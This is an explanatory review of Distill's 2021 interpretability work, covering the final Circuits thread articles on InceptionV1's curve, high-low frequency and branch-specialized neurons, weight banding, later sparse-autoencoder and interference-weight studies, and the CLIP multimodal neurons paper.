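# Distill in 2021: the last Circuits articles, multimodal neurons in CLIP, and the journal's hiatus

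## Distill and the Circuits thread before 2021

Distill was an online scientific journal for machine learning, known for careful explanations and interactive diagrams. In a series called the Circuits thread, researchers reported what the individual parts of one image-recognition network compute. The last five articles appeared between 27 January and 8 April 2021. On 4 March, largely the same team published a separate Distill paper about CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. On 2 July the editors put the journal on hiatus because, as Distill (2021) explained, they had come to doubt that it should be a journal at all. The technical work from this period is hard to follow without the vocabulary and claims that the thread introduced in 2020.

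### The journal

Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 together with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. In *Distill*, their launch announcement, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that none of machine learning's many conferences and journals specialized in explanation, and that traditional venues could not publish interactive diagrams. Researchers got little academic credit for making them, and Carter and Olah hoped that a peer-reviewed journal would change that. In *Distill*, a post on Y Combinator's blog, steering committee member Nielsen (2017) described the ideal article as a single environment of text, code, data and graphics, where readers could change a model and immediately see the effect.

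The editors were volunteers who also had research jobs. By August 2018 they had published 12 papers. An editor might spend 20 to 80 hours on mentoring for a single article, according to Distill (2018). Arvind Satyanarayan, who came from data visualization and human-computer interaction, joined them that year. The journal's three editors-in-chief were Carter, Olah and Satyanarayan.

Distill ran peer review through GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. An editor first judged whether a submission suited the journal, then brought in outside reviewers, and anyone could raise further problems after publication. According to Distill's instructions for authors, reviews of published articles were always public, and editors could not help judge submissions they had written. This last rule applied to the Circuits work because two editors, Olah and Carter, were among its authors.

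### One neuron and its weights

The thread focused on InceptionV1, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill's page for the thread described as a large number, but one that a group effort could tackle.

A neuron is one unit of the network. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, the same neuron operates at every position in the image and produces one number at each. That number depends on the neurons of the layer before:

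$$h_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, h_i(p+d)\Big)$$

Here $h_j(p)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at position $p$, $i$ runs over the neurons of the preceding layer, and $d$ runs over the offsets in a small window around $p$. The network learns the weights $W_{ij}(d)$ and the constant $b_j$ in training. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. When the total is below zero, the output is zero, and researchers say that the neuron does not fire.

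Ten neurons in a fairly early layer, mixed3b, respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the thread, traced how one of them gets its input. Most of it comes from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up along a longer arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it all along that arc. The next neuron in the family has the same overall pattern of weights, rotated.

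A feature is the property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to, in this case a curve at one orientation. A circuit is a small set of features and the weights that connect them. The early curve detectors, the later one and the grids of weights between them make up a circuit, and researchers can read its weights as a method for detecting curves.

This reading is a simplification. InceptionV1 computes this step in two stages, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring a cut-off at zero between the stages. They also set aside many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

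### Finding out what a neuron does

Feature visualization is the quickest way to test whether a neuron is a curve detector. The procedure, described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change to make the chosen neuron fire more, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but has no recognizable content. Researchers therefore penalize fine-grained noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image a little at each step so that only robust patterns survive. For the curve neurons, the result is reliably a picture of curves. The link between the curves and the neuron's firing is causal, because the procedure added everything in the picture to raise the activation.

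But feature visualization shows an extreme case, and a neuron may behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activity. Studying those levels requires dataset examples, which are real images that make the neuron fire at a given strength, usually its strongest. These images can also mislead. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate curve neuron 379 show clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs might well conclude that it detects clocks.

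The thread's June 2020 article on these ten neurons went much further. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to each. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest responses went with curves. But strong responses are very rare. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images with weak responses. When the team weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and some of the images labelled as having no curve did contain faint ones. That explanation is plausible, though 55% is lower than the name "curve detector" suggests.

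Two other tests come from visual neuroscience. In the first, which used synthetic stimuli, the researchers drew curves and varied the orientation, curvature and background one at a time. Simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, while straight lines and sharp corners produced no strong response. The detectors are brittle, since barely visible changes to a drawing could change the activation by several standard deviations. In the second, a tuning test, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As that neuron's response faded, the next one in the family began to fire. Together, the ten neurons covered the full circle of orientations, except for a few gaps that other neurons partly fill.

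*Zoom In* adds three arguments based on the weights. Researchers can read a way of detecting curves from the incoming weights, as above. They can check whether the later neurons that use the curve detectors should need curves, as detectors for circles and spirals would. They can also set every weight by hand according to the supposed method and see whether the resulting neurons behave like the originals. None of these tests is specific to curves. The essay concedes that even together they can't rule out that the neurons also respond to a rare second stimulus nobody has found.

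### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The essay, dated 10 March 2020, generalized from cases like this one to neural networks as a whole. Olah and colleagues made deliberately strong claims, following the model of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists kept two of them, but the third was badly wrong.

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer; often a single neuron is enough.
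2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay calls this universality.

Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some published work suggested that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, or that the neurons which look meaningful matter less than the ones that don't. The team's evidence against this included the curve detectors and a less intuitive family, the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The team had also spent thousands of hours looking at neurons, which persuaded them that the typical one is understandable. The detailed studies are good evidence about the neurons they cover, but the claim about typical neurons rests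 on the team's own judgement, which an outsider could not easily check.

The most striking example for the second claim was a circuit for dog heads. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other, and then neurons that respond to either. The network could have used a cruder solution and responded to any jumble of eyes, snout and fur. The claim is also falsifiable, unlike much work on interpretability (the study of how trained networks work inside), because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

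Universality had the least support. The essay's evidence, which it called "anecdotal", was that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appeared in four well-known image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and that some low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlation is weak evidence because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features. Nobody had done a proper test, which would characterize several features in many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. If universality fails, researchers can still study the circuits of a few important models one by one, but they can't expect to build a common catalogue of features.

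### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization of this neuron shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property common to all three. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had shown the same neuron in 2017 and suggested that neurons might be the wrong unit for understanding a network.

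Neurons with several meanings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which can't be considered separately.

*Zoom In* offered an explanation it called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, a middle layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no clean car detector, and the weights spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Overlapping features interfere slightly with each other, which does little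 harm if they seldom appear together, as with dogs and cars. The weights show the car signal being spread out, but the team only conjectured that this happens in order to save neurons.

This is why the first claim is about directions and not only neurons. It also makes the claim harder to use, because someone has to find the right directions, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) said its team had "almost no clue" how to choose them. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later tried something close to the second idea on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and the circuits they recovered often contained neurons that matched natural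 concepts. The difficulty remains for ordinary models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) still treats superposition as the source of the main obstacles to reading a network directly from its weights.

### The thread and its 2020 articles

Distill adopted the thread format partly because a study of ten neurons is an odd size for a machine-learning paper. It likened the format to a workshop or an essay collection, with some of the speed of a Twitter discussion. A thread would collect short, exploratory articles, less developed than full Distill papers, along with critical comments from invited experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel, and more than 300 people had done so by June 2020. Previous authors in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed.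 The editors said the format might turn out to be terrible and planned to try two threads before deciding.

Four articles appeared in 2020:

- *Zoom In* (March) set out the three claims.
- *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (April) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families.
- *Curve Detectors* (June) tested whether the ten curve neurons really detect curves.
- *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (December) showed that many neurons are rotated, rescaled, flipped or recoloured copies of one another, with weights that mirror the symmetry.

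The April catalogue was more a working aid than a finding. It describes its neuron families as ad hoc, and many of the neurons had been studied for only a few minutes.

The December article, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), came closer to a test. Equivariance here means that transforming the image has the same effect as swapping neurons. When a curve is rotated by a tenth of a turn, for example, each curve detector's activation roughly passes to its neighbour. The researchers trained a new network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. They counted this as a successful prediction, which they considered valuable because researchers can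 easily fool themselves in this kind of work.

Although the format was open, the evidence came from a small group. The same six people, all at OpenAI when the thread began, wrote the first three articles. Four of them wrote the fourth article with Chelsea Voss, also of OpenAI.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the March 2021 paper on CLIP, was a separate Distill article rather than part of the Circuits thread. Readers can easily mistake it for another instalment because seven of the thread's authors wrote it with Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP. Distill published it with three anonymous peer reviews and under its own identifier, outside the numbered series that the thread's articles share. The journal's front page also lists the thread and the CLIP paper separately.

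## The five Circuits articles of January to April 2021

The thread's 2020 articles were mostly about what particular neurons respond to. In 2021 the team focused on the weights. Two articles each explained how a family of neurons produces its responses, one explained the methods, and two looked for patterns on the scale of a whole layer.

### How InceptionV1 detects curves

*Curve Detectors* had left open how ten neurons in layer mixed3b come to respond to curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) gave their answer on 30 January in *Curve Circuits*, the most ambitious of the five articles. The circuit runs through the first five layers of the network and has about 50,000 weights, but its outline is short:

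1. Neurons in the first layer act as Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge or stripe at one orientation.
2. Gabor filters combine into proto-lines, which are crude line detectors.
3. Proto-lines build proper lines and early curves, and the lines contribute to the early curves too.
4. Lines and early curves combine into the ten curve detectors.

At each step, the positive weights lie where the simpler shape would follow the tangent of the larger one, as they do between early and later curve detectors. In an arch detector, for example, the weights from a horizontal line detector are positive at the top, where the arch runs horizontally. On the left side, where the arch climbs, the positive weights come from detectors for rising lines.

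So short an outline is possible because of equivariance, the symmetry that the thread's December 2020 article had described. Olah and colleagues took the definition from group theory:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is the image around some point, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten neurons' activations there, and $g$ is a tenth of a turn, which shifts that list by one place. The weights have a matching symmetry, at least approximately:

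$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

Here $T$ swaps each neuron for its rotated counterpart, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates as well. Only the angle between a line and a curve therefore matters, and anyone who understands one curve detector's inputs can work out those of the other nine. Many of the earlier neurons also come in rotated copies. The symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, from 50,000 weights to the equivalent of roughly 1,000.

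Olah and colleagues compared this to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program. They also noted two drawbacks. Someone has to find the families by looking carefully through neurons, and an explanation of a family will miss any copy that is wired slightly differently from the rest.

The article's main test was to build the circuit from scratch. Olah set the weights of a new network by hand, following the supposed algorithm without looking at the original weights. The team then showed both networks synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, and the hand-built neurons' responses approximately matched those of the originals. But the hand-built network couldn't handle colours and textures as the original does.

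Building working curve detectors from the theory is better evidence for it than looking at more images, since a badly wrong theory would be unlikely to produce them. The test was still favourable, because the synthetic curves were clean drawings, on which a network with no provision for texture should do best. The failure with colour and texture means that some of the original weights have functions that the short outline omits.

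Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, was impressed that people could understand 50,000 parameters well enough to write them again, and considered this a good validation of the method. Shah cautioned that the method might not scale to large language models, which have billions of parameters. Shah also wondered whether equivariance is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or peculiar to vision. The answer affects how well the method scales, because the curve circuit would have taken about 50 times as much work without equivariance.

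The ten neurons also turned out to be an incomplete list. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for curve features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of many possible features, only a few of them active at once:

$$x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In this formula, $x$ is the list of activations at one position in the image, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that the ten neurons did not cover. No single neuron corresponded to these features, so a neuron-by-neuron search had missed them.

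Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. With a stronger penalty on activity, the leftover feature shrank and the two ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the leftover was an artifact of the autoencoder. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples, not a survey. The work shows that the ten neurons are only part of how the network represents curves, but it doesn't overturn the account of how those neurons work.

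Distill's page for the thread describes *Curve Detectors* as the first of three articles on this family. The thread's list does not include the planned third article, on how common curve detectors are across models. The 2021 articles' best evidence on universality concerns a different set of neurons.

### An unexpected family

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), published on 27 January, described fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that nobody on the team had expected. Each responds to a change from fine detail to smoothness at a preferred orientation, such as the boundary between an object and a blurred background, or between the brushed metal of an MP3 player and its shiny screen. The finding addressed a reasonable worry that the thread's methods only work on features people already have in mind. Curve detectors had left that worry open, because biologists had already found them in the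 visual cortex of animals and anyone might guess that a vision system needs them.

The team found that the strongest weights into these neurons come from two clusters of neurons in the layer before. One cluster responds to fine textures and the other to smooth ones, and all the detectors draw on the same two clusters. To check that the clusters were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few additive components. In the notation of the previous section, it gives

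$$W_{ij}(d) \approx a_i\, s_j(d) + b_i\, t_j(d), \qquad a_i, b_i \ge 0$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed mixtures of the earlier neurons, shared by all the detectors, while $s_j$ and $t_j$ are maps that tell where each mixture excites or inhibits detector $j$. Synthetic patterns confirmed what the mixtures do. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both mostly ignored orientation. The orientation comes from the maps. A detector for detail on the left has positive weights from the high-frequency mixture on the left and negative ones on the right, with the low-frequency mixture arranged the opposite way. Rotating the maps gives the other members of the family.

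In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight detect some kind of boundary. These neurons usually respond similarly whichever side has the detail, which makes sense if a change in sharpness is one more sign that an object has ended.

In AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, similar families sit between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The researchers factored the weights in AlexNet, the residual network and InceptionV3, and recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency component in each. InceptionV1 passes its signals through a narrow intermediate layer at this point, which might produce two tidy components by itself, but the researchers found similar components in networks without that layer.

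*Zoom In* had called for evidence that the same feature, connected by the same pattern of weights, forms in different models. The article provided that evidence for this one family, but all the models were image classifiers of broadly similar design, and most had been trained on the same photographs.

### Specialized branches

Even a complete account of the curve detectors would cover a tiny part of InceptionV1, and the team considered the small scale of circuits one of their main limitations. *Branch Specialization* (2021), published on 5 April, looked for larger structures. Many networks have branches, which are parallel sequences of layers that can't exchange information until they rejoin. Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches, with windows of different sizes.

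Layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, of which 96 belong to the branch with a five-by-five window. The team had identified 30 curve-related neurons in the layer, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 were in that branch. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of landing there, the probability would be

$$\left(\frac{96}{480}\right)^{30} = 0.2^{30} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-21}$$

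or less than 1 in $10^{20}$. The exact figure is smaller still, because every curve neuron in the branch leaves one fewer place for the next. In the layer before, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour were in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons, which has a probability of less than 1 in $10^8$.

These numbers rule out luck, but the five-by-five branch also has the largest window, and a large window may simply suit curves. The team replied that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, contain fairly similar features and work at the same scale. If window size alone explained the specialization, the five-by-five branch of mixed3a should also contain curves, and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does. This is a good reply, though window size could still determine which features end up in a branch once specialization begins.

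AlexNet avoids much of this difficulty. Its designers split the first two layers in half to train the network efficiently on two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one half and colour detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks, or train on photographs of places.

Why would the same division keep appearing? The team suggested that ordinary networks already contain two loosely connected groups of neurons, and that branches make the grouping visible. To test this, they took the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1, which have no branches, discarded the signs and applied a singular value decomposition:

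$$|W| = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each term describes one pattern of connection, and $\sigma_k$ gives its strength. The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ assign scores to the neurons in the first and second layers, so neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same partners. The strongest pattern separated colour from black-and-white. The second seemed to separate high from low frequencies, so the team predicted that a network with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. They trained a small network with four branches, and it divided roughly as predicted, with one branch for fine black-and-white detail, one for coarser, mostly black-and-white patterns, and two for colour at different frequencies.

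The article also included one of the outside comments that the thread format was meant to attract, from Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They found it striking that specialization arose without instructions for each branch. They wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanism.

Later work with sparse autoencoders supports a weaker version of the finding. Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would stay within one. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, no feature lay wholly in the five-by-five branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, and many were spread across branches. Curve detectors were still among the most concentrated. The calculation above counts neurons, so it can't detect this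 spreading.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The Distill team had guessed that the five-by-five branch of mixed4a specializes in complex shapes, and Bozoukov's features were consistent with this. In the later layers, the corresponding branches tended to specialize in animals, first in particular poses or positions and then by body part or species. This specialization was partial, since in mixed4d the five-by-five neurons accounted for only about 40 to 60% of the typical animal-part feature. Bozoukov gives examples, not a full catalogue, so the paper has no count comparable to the 30 out of 30.

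### Bands in the last layer

In the final convolutional layer of many image classifiers, the weights form horizontal stripes that look nothing like the weights elsewhere in the network. Ludwig Schubert, one of the Circuits researchers, found this pattern, called weight banding, by accident and thought it was a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021), published on 8 April as the thread's last article, investigates its cause.

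Their explanation involves global average pooling, a step that many networks apply just before the final classification. It replaces each neuron's grid of activations with a single average:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{p} h_j(p)$$

for a grid of seven by seven positions. The average retains how much of a feature the image contains and loses where it was. Petrov and colleagues proposed that the network compensates by encoding vertical position in the weights beforehand. Horizontal stripes would do this, because they distinguish up from down and ignore left and right.

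"Weight Banding" tested the idea on a simplified network that reliably produced bands. Rotating all the training images by 90 degrees made the bands vertical, so their direction comes from the images rather than the software. Removing the pooling step made the bands disappear. The classifier could then use each position separately, but its final layer had 49 times as many weights, and it overfitted the training images.

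In a third experiment, the team averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position. The bands vanished from the last layer, as the theory predicts, but the team was surprised to find that clear bands remained in the layer before it.

They then retrained three standard networks from scratch. Rotation turned the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but left VGG19's weights looking much the same. Pooling evidently causes banding in some networks, but it can't be necessary in all of them. The researchers had changed the design of a network and watched a structure inside it appear or disappear, a kind of evidence that was rare in the thread.

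Petrov and colleagues had no practical advice to offer and didn't know whether banding was good or bad for a network. They wrote that real understanding ought to help people design better networks, but that it was unclear whether interpretability had yet done so, and that this "hints at significant limitations in our work".

### Can anyone read a whole network from its weights?

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe the methods behind these results in *Visualizing Weights*, published on 4 February. They compare a trained network to a compiled computer program whose source code is lost. The weights are like machine instructions, and the neurons are like registers, the slots in which a processor holds values. Someone who reverse engineers a program has to name those values before the instructions make sense. Feature visualizations do this for neurons automatically.

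Often the interesting connection skips a layer. In those cases the team multiplied the layers' weights together, as *Zoom In* had done for the curve detectors, and called the result expanded weights. For example, one neuron in mixed3b takes its main inputs from several detectors that contrast black-and-white with colour. This is hard to interpret directly, but the expanded weights show that the detectors together check for an absence of colour in the centre.

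This shortcut can fail badly, and boundary detectors are the team's example. Let $h$ be the amount by which fine detail on the left exceeds fine detail on the right. One high-low frequency detector responds roughly as $\max(0, h)$ and its mirror image as $\max(0, -h)$. A boundary detector that adds them gets

$$\max(0, h) + \max(0, -h) = |h|$$

which is large whenever the two sides differ. Without the cut-offs at zero, which expanded weights ignore, the sum is $h - h = 0$, and the expanded weights wrongly suggest that fine detail has no influence on the boundary detector.

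Another problem is the number of weights. The researchers generally looked at the largest ones and left the many small ones unexamined. Voss and colleagues admitted that they didn't know how much the small weights mattered, but they suspected from the polysemantic neurons that it could be a lot.

Later research showed that large weights can mislead as well. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied connections that exist only because a network has packed its features too tightly. Their simplest model squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

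$$x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Ideally, $W^{\top}W$ would connect each feature only to itself. That is impossible with 20 dimensions for 100 features, and the leftover connections between unrelated features are interference weights. When the researchers trained two models from different random starting points, only the useful weights matched. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights wouldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues stressed that the note was preliminary, but thought interference might be the fundamental obstacle to reading whole circuits.

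*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* then demonstrated the problem in a trained one-layer network. The largest direct weight from the fragment "IN" was to the continuation "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Whenever that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. The researchers could delete the least effective 70% of the connections with little harm to the model's predictions. But they had first written out every indirect connection separately, 331 million in all, so the remaining 30% still outnumbered the original model's 2.9 million parameters by more than 30 to 1.

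Neither note examined InceptionV1. The hand-built curve network offers some reassurance about that model, since weights chosen to implement the supposed algorithm did produce curve detectors. But few circuits have been tested this way, and a diagram of a neuron's largest weights is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021.

Some of the largest research groups have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at the AI company Anthropic, from long-term work on fully understanding networks' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change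 was made for largely practical reasons, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and investigators need to find out why some models have misbehaved.

Cammarata, first author of *Curve Circuits*, has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons of InceptionV1, and that researchers can study networks neuron by neuron after all. Cammarata attributes the problem to flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools, which made those layers look worse. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret.

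Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as easy. Overloaded late layers also don't obviously explain Gorton's double-curve neuron, which is in an early layer. Clean neurons wouldn't be enough to remove interference either. The faulty weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two pieces of text whose meaning nobody disputes, and arises because thousands of such pieces share a channel only 256 numbers wide.

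## Multimodal neurons in CLIP, March 2021

The Circuits thread studied a network that had learned to sort photographs into fixed categories. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from pictures and captions on the internet. Goh and colleagues found neurons near its output for public figures, emotions and regions of the world, which are much more abstract than curves or dog heads. They also found that a handwritten label could change how CLIP classified an object.

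### How CLIP matches pictures with text

CLIP has an image side, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text side, which does the same for a piece of text. In the models that Goh and colleagues examined, the image side is a convolutional network and the text side is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

The training is contrastive, which means that CLIP learns to tell a picture's own caption from the captions of other pictures. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP's probability that caption $j$ belongs to picture $i$ is

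$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the captions in the batch and $\tau$ is a learned constant. Training raises this probability for the true pairs, and also does the reverse, choosing a picture for each caption.

The same formula can be used for zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the description that best matches the picture. In March 2021, Stanislav Fort reported in *Pixels still beat text* that this method reached 87.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

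A linear probe is the older alternative. Researchers leave the image side unchanged and train a simple classifier on top of it, with a fixed weight for each neuron and class. This requires labelled examples and doesn't use the text side.

### Neurons that respond to words in pictures

"Multimodal" here describes only the image side of CLIP, where single neurons respond both to a thing and to a picture of its written name. Goh and colleagues found this more interesting than agreement between the image and text sides, which they expected because CLIP's training rewards it.

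"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares neurons in CLIP to one that Quiroga and colleagues described in a human brain in 2005. That neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to the text "Halle Berry". CLIP's closest counterpart is a Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, to comic-book drawings, and to the word "spider". InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects faces, but it doesn't respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

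The team found multimodal neurons in all four CLIP models they examined. An earlier version, trained to write captions word by word instead of matching them to images, had similar features, so contrastive training can't be the whole explanation. The team suggested that training on captions forces a vision model to learn topics; for example, a model can't caption a photograph of a politician well without recognizing the politician.

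The parallel with the brain has limits. The Spider-Man neuron also fires for other heroes and villains from the same stories, and a neuron for mornings fires for breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compared these neurons to topics in a language model and avoided the term "concept neurons", which might lead people to read too much into them. CLIP's neurons also resemble the brain's only in what they respond to. The team did not trace them back through the weights, as *Curve Circuits* had done for curve detectors, so their account lacks the detail needed to rebuild the Spider-Man neuron by hand.

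### Testing the labels

The team checked a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had clear separate meanings, and the team could not explain the remaining 6%. Like the Circuits thread's claim about typical neurons, these figures depend on the researchers' own judgement.

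The researchers tested a few neurons much more thoroughly. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted about 650 images that excited or inhibited one of these neurons to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that raised its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

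Some images inhibited the neuron, including four connected with black and gay rights. To test more images like these, the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each. Most of these results pushed the neuron's activation roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

These tests show what a strong response means, but not how reliably a picture of Trump produces one. Activations near zero are far more common than strong ones, so any pictures of Trump that failed to activate the neuron strongly would be hard to find among them. As a partial check, the team measured the neuron's response to photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone, and the photographs of Trump produced by far the strongest response.

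A neuron's meaning can also change with its level of activity. One of three Africa neurons in the main model responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium levels of activity, which are far more common, it responds mostly to people's ethnicity.

About 4% of the neurons are regional. To estimate this, the researchers showed the model pictures of English words and noted which five activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons, or 2.5%, all five words were explicitly geographic. Including neurons that respond to words such as "hockey", for Canada, raises the estimate to 4%, and a looser definition could raise it to 8%. Many regional neurons also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map, which is good evidence that they represent more than a list of names.

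Ordinary feature visualization works poorly on such neurons, because it tends to blend a face, a logo and a word into one muddled image or to show only one of them. The team's solution was faceted feature visualization:

1. They collect pictures on one theme, such as faces or text.
2. They train a linear probe on an earlier layer to tell these pictures from ordinary ones.
3. They optimize an image to excite the chosen neuron and also to score highly on the probe, counting only the parts of the earlier layer's activity that help excite the neuron.

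Repeating this with other themes gives a separate picture of each thing the neuron responds to.

### How neurons combine

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so CLIP must represent some emotions by combining neurons. To find the combinations, Goh and colleagues simplified the last step of the model, ignoring how it pools information from different positions in the image. The score for a picture and a text is then approximately

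$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. Once someone has chosen the text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is simply a list with one weight $w_n$ for each image neuron. For prompts such as "I am feeling jealous", two neurons stand out, one for success and one for grumpiness:

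$$x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}} = \sum_n w_n x_n \approx w_{\text{success}}\, x_{\text{success}} + w_{\text{grumpy}}\, x_{\text{grumpy}}$$

A picture that excites both neurons should therefore match "jealous" better than a picture that excites only one. By the same method, "bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, and "intimate" is a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness.

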